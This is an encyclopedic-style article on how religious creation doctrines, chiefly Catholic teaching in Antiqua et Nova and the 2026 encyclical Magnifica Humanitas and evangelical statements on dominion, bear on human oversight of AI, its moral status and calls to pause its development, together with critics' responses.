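# Religious Teaching on Creation and the Control of Artificial Intelligence

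## Creation doctrines and three questions about AI

Creation doctrines are religious teachings about God as maker, the world as something God made, and the human place between the two. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all broadly teach that one God made the world and gave humans a particular task in it. Theologians worked these ideas out in arguments over idols, land, animals and medicine, long before computers existed. In recent years religious writers have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). American evangelical leaders signed a statement of principles in 2019, and two Vatican departments issued a long note in January 2025. Pope Leo XIV then signed an encyclical on the subject, a letter of formal teaching to the whole Catholic Church, on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

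Much of this writing assumes that what people believe about God as maker shapes what they want done about AI. Someone who believes that God made humans, and only humans, in his likeness has a reason for keeping machines under human authority that an atheist lacks. But an atheist may want the same thing for other reasons, in which case the belief explains less than it seems to. Testing the assumption requires being clear about what the doctrines are, what "done about AI" covers, and whose beliefs a religious statement expresses.

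### The basic ideas

The *image of God* comes from Genesis 1:27, where God makes humans in his own image. Jews and Christians take the verse to mean that every human being has a special dignity, though they have long disagreed about what the likeness is. Some point to reason, others to the job of representing God on earth. If the likeness were simply reason, a machine that reasoned well would start to look like a rival to humans. The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* treats intelligence as an essential part of the image but does not make dignity depend on using it. On this teaching, a patient in a coma has a dignity that a chatbot lacks, even though the patient can do nothing that the chatbot does.

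*Stewardship* is the duty to look after a world that belongs to God and that humans hold only in trust. The text usually cited for it is Genesis 2:15, where God puts the first human in a garden to till it and keep it. A steward is like a tenant farmer, who may plough, plant and sell the crop but has to hand the field back in good order.

*Dominion* is the authority over other creatures that God gives humans in Genesis 1. Humans exercise it when they harness an ox, for example. Evangelical writers on AI add that humans may not pass this authority on. WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* reports that the signatories of the 2019 statement wrote that nobody should use AI to "usurp or subvert" the dominion and stewardship that God entrusted to humanity alone. Dominion is often paired with stewardship, which refers to the duties that come with this authority.

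*Co-creation* is the view that when people make things, they share in God's continuing work of creation. On this view, a plant breeder who raises a hardier wheat carries creation a little further. The Vatican departments don't use the word, but they borrow the idea, and the phrase "collaboration of man and woman with God", from the Catholic catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching.

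*Idolatry* means treating a made thing as a god. The standard example is the golden calf that the Israelites cast and worshipped in Exodus 32. The Vatican departments think AI could tempt people more than the old idols did, because the idols of Psalm 115 have mouths but cannot speak, while AI at least seems to. *God, Humanity and AI*, an article from the Trans-European Division of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, cites a real case, the "church of AI" that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

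*Playing God* is the charge that humans are taking on a power that belongs to God alone. It differs from idolatry, which is the worship of something people made. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), by a scholar at Emory University's law school, gives the example of Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who took the chair of an Italian government commission on AI in 2024 and criticised Silicon Valley for its "tendency to play God". Using the phrase doesn't reliably indicate a person's theology, though. The policy research organisation RAND put it in the headline of a newspaper commentary, *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), and many people with no religion use it to mean roughly "reckless".

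These ideas can support conflicting decisions. A Christian engineer might have to decide whether to help train a much more capable AI model. If she thinks of her work as co-creation, her skill is a gift from God and using it well honours the giver, so she has a reason to build. If she fears playing God, she has a reason to refuse. If she thinks as a steward, she would want to know who will look after the system, whom it could hurt, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Creation doctrine includes no agreed rule for ranking the three ideas, and official texts tend to draw on more than one. Near its end, *Antiqua et Nova* describes technological progress as part of God's plan for creation, a few pages after warning about idols.

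The belief that God alone can create life can support opposite conclusions about AI. In June 2023, delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, voted for a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. In a single clause, they confessed that God alone has the power to create life and declared that no technology will ever be able to usurp God's power. This belief can serve as a warning against trying to take God's place, which might justify a ban, or as reassurance that nobody could succeed. Read as reassurance, it makes the charge of playing God much less urgent. Human dominion has no such guarantee, since people could hand their decisions over to machines. This may be why evangelical writers insist so strongly that humans stay in charge and say much less about stopping AI development.

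### Oversight, moral status and pause

"What should be done about AI?" bundles together three questions.

*Oversight* means arrangements by which identifiable people can check, correct, stop and answer for an AI system. It is a large part of AI control, the wider effort to keep these systems under human direction. The question of *moral status* is whether an AI could have interests or dignity that others must respect for its own sake. A *pause* is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI.

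Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A child has full moral status, but parents still make most of the child's decisions. A dam has no moral status, but people still want dams inspected. Nuclear warheads have no moral status either, and many people want countries to stop making them, while hardly anyone wants to stop building dams. Legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties in law, is a separate matter. A company can own land and sue, but nobody supposes that it can suffer.

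The same holds for AI. In *Antiqua et Nova* the Vatican departments call AI "a tool, not a person", which settles its moral status for them but not whether people should make more of it. They go on to argue for human responsibility at every stage of a decision while welcoming good uses. Another reader could consistently agree that AI is a tool and still want a pause, on the ground that some tools are too dangerous to build. Someone who thinks an AI might have moral status could, just as consistently, want looser control, because it is wrong to dominate a being that matters. They could also want firm control anyway, as with children, or a pause, so that nobody creates beings whom humans would go on to mistreat.

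Some doctrines bear more directly on one question than on another. Dominion is closest to oversight, because it is a teaching about who holds authority. The image of God is closest to moral status but doesn't settle it. If only humans bear the image, AI lacks that particular dignity, but it could still have a moral claim on people. Animals don't bear the image either, and most believers think it is wrong to torment them. No doctrine on the list gives a plain yes or no on whether to pause AI development.

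Readers often mistake religious statements urging caution in the use of existing AI systems for calls to stop developers from building new ones. Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention said they wanted neither "uncritical embrace" of AI nor "fearful rejection". They asked leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with great care, a request that covers development as well as use. The Vatican departments recommend judging individual applications of AI in their settings, which presupposes that the applications exist.

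Some positions fall in between. Pope Francis, whom the departments quote, wanted countries to reconsider developing weapons that find and strike targets without a human decision, and to prohibit their use. That would halt one kind of product, and a person could support it while hoping for medical AI as soon as possible. Abstaining from AI is different because it doesn't require anyone else to stop building it. The Emory scholar describes Yaqub Chaudhary's hope, from an Islamic perspective, for a world in which individuals and communities can opt out of AI, and mentions a reader of the Jewish website Chabad.org who believes that Jewish tradition forbids using AI altogether.

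### How much weight a religious statement carries, and for whom

Religious texts on AI differ a great deal in authority, and an outsider can easily mistake a committee's opinion for a commandment.

Catholic teaching has the most formal scale. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), from the Vatican's doctrinal office (now the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith), sets out what Catholics owe to each level of teaching. An infallible declaration that God has revealed something calls for the assent of faith. Most papal teaching, including encyclicals, does not claim to be definitive, and Catholics owe it "religious submission of will and intellect", which must be sincere and not merely outward. Documents from the doctrinal office share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority if he expressly approves them. Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025, so the note has more standing than a discussion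 paper. An encyclical is issued in the pope's own name, and *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on ecumenism.net, calls the move from the note to the encyclical a leap in authority. Under *Donum Veritatis*, however, both belong to the same category, teaching that is owed religious submission.

The Congregation added the qualification that when Church authorities intervene in an ongoing debate, their statements can mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and it may take years to tell which is which. *Antiqua et Nova* contains both. The teaching that God made humans in his image is doctrine, but the claim that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" is partly a judgement about machines as of January 2025. A Catholic engineer could accept the doctrine but dispute the judgement.

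By contrast, Southern Baptist churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting to vote on resolutions. The Southern Baptist Convention's page *Resolutions* defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, whereas a motion calls for action. *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings*, from the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions, says that a resolution is nonbinding, represents only the messengers present that year, and cannot govern any local church. *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (Religion News Service, 2026) also describes the eleven resolutions adopted in June 2026 as nonbinding.

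However, a resolution may be better evidence of what believers think than an encyclical, even though it binds nobody. An encyclical records what the pope teaches, whether or not Catholics agree with him, while a resolution passes only if a majority of the messengers voting support it.

Islam and Judaism have no pope, and no body whose rulings all Muslims or all Jews accept. A *fatwa* is a Muslim scholar's opinion on a point of religious law, usually in reply to a question. Unlike a court's judgment, it normally depends on the questioner's trust in the scholar, and another scholar may give the opposite answer. There are exceptions in some states, such as Malaysia, where publication in the official gazette can give a fatwa legal force for Muslims in the state concerned. A *responsum* is a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. Its authority comes from the rabbi's learning and from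 the community that looks to that rabbi, so conflicting responsa can each be valid in their own communities. This kind of authority is personal, which is one reason Rabbi Yehuda Shurpin of Chabad.org, whom the Emory scholar cites, doubts that AI could replace a rabbi. Shurpin says that besides giving accurate information, it matters that the rabbi practises within the community and prays for God's help.

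An interfaith charter such as the Rome Call for AI Ethics commits only those who sign it, and only as far as they keep their word; the Emory scholar notes that religious statements on AI ethics generally lack any means of enforcement. The charter also needs wording that Catholics, Muslims, Buddhists and software companies can all sign, which leaves little room for any one tradition's account of creation.

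None of these texts obliges a government or an AI company to do anything unless a state has given it force in its own law.

### What it means for a doctrine to predict a stance

A religious body can cite a doctrine for its position without the doctrine having made any difference to the position. To *predict* a stance, a doctrine has to go with a difference: people or bodies who hold it must differ from similar people or bodies who do not. In symbols, let *D* stand for holding the doctrine, *S* for taking the stance, and *X* for everything else that might matter, such as age, education, country and politics. Then *D* predicts *S* when

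P(*S* | *D*, *X*) ≠ P(*S* | not *D*, *X*)

that is, when the chance of taking the stance differs between believers and non-believers who are alike in other respects. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who believe in the image of God want strict laws on AI. That figure tells you nothing until you know the share among comparable people who lack the belief. If it is also 80 per cent, the doctrine predicts nothing about such laws, however sincerely believers appeal to it.

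Institutions are hard to compare in this way because there are few of them and no two are much alike. The Emory scholar mentions a United Nations expert panel that in 2024 called the need for global governance of AI "irrefutable" without arguing from Genesis. Where the Vatican and the UN both want rules, creation doctrine gives Catholics a reason to want them, but others reached the same position without it. Religions are also hard to compare. David Zvi Kalman, who writes on Jewish thought and AI, thought in 2024 that it was too early to say whether Muslim, Catholic and Jewish approaches to AI are essentially identical or differ significantly.

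*God or the Machine?* (2026) linked higher religiosity (how religious a person is) to more negative attitudes to AI in samples of 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans. Religiosity is only a rough proxy for doctrine, since a person may pray every day and seldom think about Genesis. The American survey therefore also measured belief in the image of God and aversion to playing God, which comes much closer to testing the doctrines. Because everyone in that survey was religious, it only compares believers with other believers.

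Other researchers compare whole groups. Fel and Kozak (2025) studied the emotions that Christians, non-Christians and non-believers have about AI, and found that Christians' feelings were moderate and slightly more positive than negative. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, expected more religious people to be more open to moral advice from AI, because religious life accustoms them to seeking guidance from many sources. Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş ran eight experiments and found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations on things like films, financial products and dental treatment. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reported their results in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*. Someone could take an AI's advice on a film and still want a law that keeps humans in charge of AI, or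 feel anxious about AI and want no law at all, so findings about trust and anxiety don't show what people think about oversight, moral status or a pause.

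## Catholic teaching: why people must answer for machines

The Catholic Church has set out its case for human oversight of AI in two texts: *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a note of January 2025, and *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. *Rerum Novarum* was Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter defending the rights of industrial workers. Later popes added to it, developing Catholic social teaching, a body of doctrine on work, property and government. Leo XIV draws on both this teaching and the doctrine of creation, and it is easy to credit the doctrine of creation with conclusions that come from the social teaching.

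### From God's image to human responsibility

The argument begins with the image of God. The Vatican departments count intelligence as an essential part of that image, so paragraphs 13 to 29 of *Antiqua et Nova* explain what they mean by intelligence.

The departments start from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who distinguished reason, which works through a question step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. A student uses reason to check a proof line by line and intellect to see why the theorem had to be true. Aquinas treated the two as workings of one intelligence, and the departments add that this intelligence belongs to the whole person, body included. In paragraph 17 they write that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. They also say that people learn with and through one another and want the truth even when it is of no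 use to them. Their examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others miss and a friend who knows the right word to say.

By this standard, the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, measures too little. The departments object in paragraph 11 that it assesses only the machine's responses, not how the machine produced them. In paragraph 35 they conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and that people should not think of it as an artificial form of that intelligence.

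Leo makes this argument briefly in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, and Yuval Levin reproduces most of the paragraph in The New Atlantis' *Idols of the Valley*. Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often do so faster than people can. He says they have no body or experiences, and do not know from within what love or work means. They also have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) found his account of the intellect too brief and hazy to affect the debate about AI consciousness, given how much Catholic tradition has to say on the subject. The 2025 note explains the reasoning behind paragraph 99 better.

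Paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova* defines a moral agent as a subject of moral responsibility who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It holds that humans fit this definition and machines do not, and it quotes Pope Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A program that sorts loan applications chooses between "approve" and "refuse" according to criteria or statistics, but it cannot regret refusing the wrong person or make amends.

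So far this shows only that the machine is not responsible, and it could still turn out that nobody is, as with a landslide. The departments answer that people remain responsible because they chose to delegate. People design the systems and pick the purposes, and the departments write in paragraph 46 that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". They therefore ask in paragraph 44 for accountability at each stage of the process, even though they admit that deep neural networks make it hard to trace how a system reached its answer.

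Leo makes the same demand in paragraph 105. In *RTMH*, a commentary on the encyclical, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is not Catholic, summarises the paragraph as requiring that responsibility be clear at every stage, that someone account for each decision, and that people be able to challenge it. For the loan program, those responsible might be the engineers who trained it, the bank that bought it and the manager who lets it run unattended.

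Leo is strictest about war. He rules out handing lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He wants a particular person to be responsible for every potentially lethal decision, and he wants systems that let others reconstruct afterwards how that person reached it. Accountability here requires that a person made the choice, not only that someone can be blamed for it.

Leo also has a reason for keeping people involved that has little to do with blame. In paragraphs 102 and 103 he worries about algorithms that decide who deserves a benefit, because a machine lacks compassion, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change". Mowshowitz replies that strict rules often serve poor people better than human discretion does, because poor people lack connections and are often unfairly mistrusted. He says that in American college admissions the SAT, a standardised test,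 wins far more places for poor students than "holistic" judgement by admissions staff. He may well be right about admissions, but a narrower claim than Leo's is much easier to defend. A rule that is fair on average can still treat one applicant absurdly, and that applicant needs someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

### Why Leo denies that AI is neutral

Leo holds, as Commonweal explains his view, that every technical artifact carries choices and priorities within it, and therefore responsibilities. In paragraph 104, he rejects the common claim that a tool is neutral and only its use is good or bad. If that were true of AI, nearly all the responsibility would fall on the user, and the companies that design the systems could avoid it.

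When a lender trains a model to minimise defaults, somebody decides that a missed payment counts against the borrower but the illness that caused it does not count. The clerk who reads the score never sees that choice, though it determines the outcome. The Vatican departments made a similar point in paragraph 41 of *Antiqua et Nova*, where they wrote that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators.

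This strengthens the case for accountability but doesn't single out AI. Mowshowitz points out that phones, computers and laws also enter into processes that affect people's lives, and he thinks Leo never supplies a principle that separates AI from them. Mowshowitz has a point if we consider only paragraph 104, because Leo says there that no technology is morally neutral. A better candidate for that principle is in paragraph 98, where Leo says that even the developers don't know much about how these systems work.

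### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens the encyclical with two building projects from the Hebrew Bible (paragraphs 7 to 10). In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem and organises the inhabitants to rebuild its ruined walls. The third chapter lists the families and trades who each repaired a section, some of them opposite their own houses.

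Both stories are about construction, so Leo is not asking people to choose between using technology and going without it, as he says himself. He cares about who builds and for what purpose. He faults Babel for sacrificing human dignity to efficiency and for trying to reach heaven without God's blessing. He also warns of a "Babel syndrome", which includes the worship of profit and the pretence that a single language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into data. Commonweal reads the contrast as one between concentrating power and distributing it. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) similarly describes Leo's Babel as a civilisation of concentration, self-sufficiency and technical mastery.

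Leo's reading of the Babel story in Genesis is odd, as Mowshowitz noticed, because nobody in the story makes a profit or exploits a worker. God steps in because people with a common language will be able to do whatever they plan, so the problem seems to be that the project was succeeding. After readers corrected him, Mowshowitz accepted that Leo was probably following Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. In *City of God*, Augustine divided humanity into two cities, one built on love of God and the other on love of self. On that reading, the details of the Babel story matter less.

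Mowshowitz still wanted to know which way of building works. Families can repair a wall by each taking a section, but the most capable AI models come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Nehemiah's example therefore seems more useful for governing AI than for making it.

Levin, who is Jewish and friendly to Catholic social teaching, thinks Leo should have taken the Babel story further. Large language models let people and computers communicate in ordinary language instead of code, which Levin sees as something like a reversal of God's punishment of Babel's builders. He wishes Leo had asked whether people might come to treat such a creation as a god. Levin calls it staggering that profit is the only idol Leo names. He cites Psalm 115, in which those who make idols become like them, and takes this to mean that people who treat their tools as gods end up as little more than tools.

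Law professor Anna Su raises a more practical difficulty in *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* (The Immanent Frame). In his account of two cities, Leo assumes that human nature stays the same and that people only have to choose well. But Aquinas held that people acquire virtues by practising them, and Su infers that they lose them through disuse. A judge who spends ten years accepting a program's recommended sentences may become worse at disagreeing with the program.

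Su's point counts against the whole scheme of accountability, because the judge would still answer for the sentence after she had stopped judging. The departments warn in paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova* against becoming overly dependent on AI for decisions. The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, goes further and says that judgement can wither even where an uncritical "human in the loop" remains. Employers can cheaply keep a person formally in charge, but they have a standing reason to skimp on the training, time and freedom to refuse that keep that person competent, because all of these cost money.

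### What the common good and subsidiarity add

Requiring someone to answer for each decision doesn't settle whom they answer to or who should have the power to decide. Leo addresses these questions with two older principles of Catholic social teaching.

The *common good* is, roughly, the set of social conditions, such as courts and clean water, that let people reach fulfilment as groups and as individuals. In his second chapter Leo accepts private property but says that owners must use it for the common good, and he includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data in this duty. Paragraph 109 applies the idea to AI companies. In Mowshowitz's summary, Leo wants people to expose the monopolies in AI and make them serve the common good. A company could accept full legal liability for its model and still fail to serve the common good if it used the model only to enrich its shareholders.

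*Subsidiarity* is the principle that people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected. Pope Pius XI set it out in 1931 in a letter that also warned against unlimited competition and concentrated power. It is often used to protect families and voluntary associations from an overbearing state. Leo also applies it to technology companies, which he thinks now violate it too. In paragraph 108 he writes that AI tends to give more power to those who already have it, and that communities should not have to live under decisions made elsewhere.

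Suppose a hospital buys software from a supplier on another continent to rank patients for treatment. The supplier has signed a contract and named a person to answer complaints, so it has met the demand for accountability, at least on paper. But if the nurses find that the software ranks elderly patients too low, they cannot change it. Under subsidiarity, the hospital, or at least the region, would have the power to alter the software or switch it off. Subsidiarity is therefore more useful than accountability for thinking about control, since people who can only complain afterwards have much less control than people who can intervene.

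Catholics and their allies disagree about what subsidiarity means for governments. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas* takes it as a caution against centralised global regulation, which would "almost surely" become a tool of the powerful. In his second chapter, Leo instead asks states to act together to protect local choice from private control. Both positions can appeal to the tradition, because subsidiarity also allows a higher authority to help when a lower one cannot do the job, as when a town council cannot audit a large AI model. The dispute is therefore mostly about questions theology won't answer, such as whether national governments can audit such models alone and whether an international regulator would stay independent of the companies it regulates.

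Mowshowitz doubts the premise too. He wants evidence that AI will make the rich richer beyond the short term, and says that global inequality has been falling for some time. If he is right, paragraph 108 is somewhat less urgent, though a patient in the hospital example would still have reason to want a say. In paragraphs 106, 107 and 110, Leo also defends slowing AI down and asks the world to "disarm" it, by which he means giving up the race for dominance.

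### The permission to build

Leo also sees good in engineers' work, writing in paragraph 111 that technological innovation can be a way of sharing in God's creating. This is the doctrine of co-creation, which the earlier note firmly supports. In paragraph 25 of that note, the Vatican departments write that people glorify God by developing their abilities in science and technology, and in paragraph 38 they say everyone should rejoice that technology has remedied evils. They expect AI to improve farming and education. A Catholic who builds a translation system for refugees may therefore think of the work as a religious duty.

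This permission gives developers extra responsibility. In the same paragraph, Leo holds them responsible for their design choices, which ought to reflect humanity. An engineer who claims a share in God's work of creation can hardly also claim that she only wrote some of the code. Leo uses co-creation, which seems to be the permissive doctrine in this debate, to make the people who build AI answer for what they build, along with those who buy and use it.

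The permission also has limits. The departments say in paragraph 38 that not every technological advance is real progress, and that the Church particularly opposes applications that threaten the sanctity of life or human dignity. Leo also warns about transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings, and posthumanism, which looks forward to merging them with machines. He thinks people often flourish through their limitations. Mowshowitz was appalled by what he took to be a defence of illness and old age, though he acknowledges that Leo calls it wise to relieve suffering. Leo's distinction between relieving suffering and enhancing people gives an engineer little help with an implant that restores a patient's memory and then improves it.

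Leo also sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become, and neither does the idea of co-creation. Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, finds it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document never discusses the existential risk from a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Mowshowitz criticises the same omission and traces it to paragraph 99. He reasons that if AI cannot think, Leo has no need to ask what happens when it thinks better than people do.

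### Can something be a tool if people grew it?

The word "tool" is important in Catholic writing on AI. The departments use it in *Antiqua et Nova*, and the encyclical's section after paragraph 99 is headed "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". But in paragraph 98 Leo describes AI in a way that makes it harder to see as a tool. He writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. He says that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how the systems function, and that scientists do not yet know how the systems represent information internally.

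The software developer Simon Willison called the description a useful account of the interpretability problem, the difficulty of finding out what goes on inside a model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads research on that problem, made a similar point at the launch. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* quotes him saying that engineers do not build AI systems the way they build a bridge or an airplane, and that the systems "are grown" on an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech.

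In paragraph 99, Leo lists what these poorly understood systems lack. Levin finds the claims intuitively right, but "too confident" for someone who has just said that he cannot define his subject. Mowshowitz thinks Leo distinguishes people from machines mostly without argument. In Experience Machines' *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026), Robert Long, who works on the possible consciousness of AI systems, argues that a more open-minded view of machine experience would better fit the spirit of paragraph 98.

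*Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a review in First Things, argues that Leo struggles for the right concepts in his chapter on AI, but calls paragraph 99 its saving grace, a declaration that should guide the faithful "in all times and places". *In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo Defends the Human Person*, also in First Things, defends the encyclical and says that its deeper subject is the human person, not AI.

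That defence helps to show what the two sides disagree about. If Leo is reporting what scientists have found inside AI systems, paragraph 98 undermines his case, since he has just said that they have found rather little. But he may be reasoning from what a human being is. On the Catholic account, understanding requires a living body, relationships and a spiritual soul. A computer program has none of these, so it doesn't understand. Not knowing how the program works inside doesn't weaken this argument, though Catholics can still dispute its premises. Leo seems to argue in both ways. His remark that AI learning is "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback" sounds like a scientific finding, but his remark that AI lacks a spiritual perspective could not be one.

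A second problem with calling AI a tool matters more for control. "Tool" can mean something that is not a person, or something that does what its user directs. A hammer is a tool in both senses. Leo's admission in paragraph 98 does not affect the first sense but seriously weakens the second, because people who cannot see how a system works cannot be sure what it will do. The departments write in paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova* that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". That is a safe claim about the "narrow" systems they describe in paragraph 8, which perform one limited function, such as predicting the path of a storm. It is less safe about a general-purpose model grown from an enormous quantity of text. The departments partly concede this in paragraph 45, where they say that people's ability to control AI may diminish as models learn more independently.

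Philosophers of technology call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. People usually answer for what they control, so if nobody controls the system, perhaps nobody answers for it. Yet ancient law and religious teaching already dealt with owners who could not predict what their property would do. In Exodus 21, when an ox gores someone to death, the owner goes free if the animal had never done such a thing before, but he is guilty if he had been warned and failed to keep it in. Nobody designed the ox in detail or thinks it has a conscience, but the owner answers for it because he chose to keep it and knew it was dangerous. A rule of this kind fits the departments' idea of delegated power, and it doesn't require AI to be an obedient tool. If anything, Leo's warning in paragraph 98 weakens companies' defense, because they can no longer say that nobody warned them.

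An ox-owner rule settles who pays, but in paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas* Leo also wants AI decisions to be open to challenge and not opaque. Readers disagree widely about how strict this requirement is. *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026) collects verdicts on the encyclical that range from "disappointingly mild" in the *New York Times* to a nearly apocalyptic reading in *Forbes*. Mowshowitz, who gives paragraph 105 one of the more severe readings, argues that nobody can make an AI system's decisions fully transparent, any more than a human mind's, so Leo has in effect prohibited such decisions and should admit it.

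His comparison with the human mind also suggests a way around this problem. Courts ask a judge for her reasons, not a scan of her brain, and an appeal court can test those reasons against the evidence and the law. If Leo means that an institution must give reasons for an AI-assisted decision and reverse it when the reasons fail, a bank or a hospital could comply. If he means that someone must be able to trace the computation itself, Mowshowitz is right that the paragraph is a ban, at least on decisions made by today's large models. The first reading seems more likely, because *Antiqua et Nova* asks in paragraph 46 for algorithms that are "transparent in their operation" while still welcoming AI's help with decisions.

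Neither text explains how people are to stop a system that has slipped out of their control. The departments ask how to make sure that AI works for people and not against them, then turn to who is responsible. Identifying who should have prevented a disaster is some help in preventing the next one, but an existential catastrophe might leave nobody to hold anyone to account. Häggström's complaint that existential risk is missing is therefore strongest here.

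### Which demands need the image of God?

Su says much of this will sound familiar to anyone who follows AI ethics. Secular writers had already argued that technology is never neutral, that people should take part in decisions, and that somebody must be responsible at every stage. She thinks the encyclical is new in placing these ideas within Catholic social doctrine. In *The Encyclical and the Lab*, Stanislav Lvovsky admires the encyclical and similarly attributes its importance to its philosophical and theological depth rather than to anything new in what Leo says about AI ethics.

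Harcourt presses the point hardest, though he agrees with Leo that human beings have a special dignity and praises the call for clear liability, which he considers one of the biggest problems in governing AI. But he denies that this dignity needs a theological foundation. He draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who asked why people do not eat people. The reason can't just be that killing for food is wrong, because then it would be fine to eat those who had already died. People do not see one another as food. They also give one another names that place them in families, and treat dead bodies with solemnity even though the intelligence is gone. Harcourt thinks these responses are part of human biology and come before any creed, and that the doctrine of the image of God is one of several attempts to put them into words.

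This matters more for some demands than for others. The demand for accountability needs hardly any theology, only the premise that a machine cannot answer for what it does. A secular lawyer can accept that premise because courts have no useful way to punish software. The demands about monopoly and local control in paragraphs 108 and 109 come from social teaching. Catholics trace that teaching back to human dignity too, but an atheist who dislikes concentrated power can reach the same demands without it. These demands would still hold if AI systems turned out to be conscious, since a company that controlled millions of conscious machines would, if anything, be more worrying.

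The image of God matters more to the claim that a person's worth has nothing to do with performance. The Vatican departments fear that if people measure human and artificial intelligence on the same scale, they will start to value each other by output, and so value the sick and the old less. If God confers human dignity, no machine can compete for it. Harcourt can make a similar claim, but his version rests on how people respond to one another, and he admits that hostile ideologies can damage their recognition of dignity. Many people already talk to chatbots as companions. If their grandchildren mourn for one, Harcourt will have to say that their responses are mistaken, and he will find it harder than Leo to explain why.

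Much of the secular case for keeping a human in charge of lethal decisions rests on the machine's mistakes, and it weakens as the mistakes become rarer. Leo's case does not depend on error rates, because he holds that nobody can reduce moral judgement to calculation. In a sentence Long quotes from paragraph 233, Leo writes that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that discerns good from evil. Some secular philosophers would agree that moral judgement is not calculation. The doctrine makes the rule permanent, so a Catholic who accepts paragraph 233 does not have to review it each time a better system appears, as an atheist regulator must who accepts human control because present systems are unreliable.

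## Protestant and other Christian statements: authority given to humans alone

Pope Leo argues mainly from what machines lack, above all a conscience. American evangelicals, Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and personal conversion, agree that machines lack one, but they start from the question of who has authority. In Genesis 1:28 God tells the first humans to fill the earth, subdue it and rule its animals. Evangelicals conclude that God gave dominion only to human beings. In their view, tools are among the things humans rule, so a person who lets a tool rule reverses the order God created.

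### Why people may not pass dominion on

The evangelical view of dominion resembles a maxim from the law of trusts, that a delegate may not delegate. Evangelicals hold that dominion belongs to God and that humans exercise it on his behalf, so they may not transfer it to AI. Similarly, if a grandmother leaves money for a child and names the child's aunt as trustee, the aunt may hire an accountant and follow his advice every time. But she may not make him trustee in her place, even if he is much better with money, because the grandmother chose her.

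Like Leo's argument from conscience, this one does not weaken as machines improve, because it does not depend on how skilled the accountant is. But it is hard to tell when someone has handed authority over. An aunt who signs whatever the accountant puts in front of her is still formally the trustee, and much of what people now hand to AI looks like that.

### The Evangelical Statement of 2019, article by article

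The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, launched *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington in April 2019. In its announcement, the ERLC reported more than 60 signatories, including pastors, seminary professors and several current and former heads of the convention. The full text appears in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), a guide to AI for churches. In each of the statement's twelve articles, the signatories affirm some things and deny others, a form that evangelicals used in 1978 to defend the belief that the Bible is without error. The denials are usually more informative, because most Christians could sign most of the affirmations.

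The first three articles contain the argument from dominion. In Article 1 the signatories affirm that God made every person in his image, with equal worth and with moral agency. They deny that technology should usurp human dominion or be assigned human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. In Article 2 they affirm that developing AI shows the creative ability God gave humans, and that using it as God wants is a form of obedience. They deny that the use of AI is morally neutral, or that AI deserves hope, worship or love. In Article 3 they affirm that AI may "inform and aid" human reasoning, even about moral questions. They deny that humans "can or should cede" their moral responsibility to any AI that will ever be created, because God will judge only humans, both for their own actions and for those of their tools.

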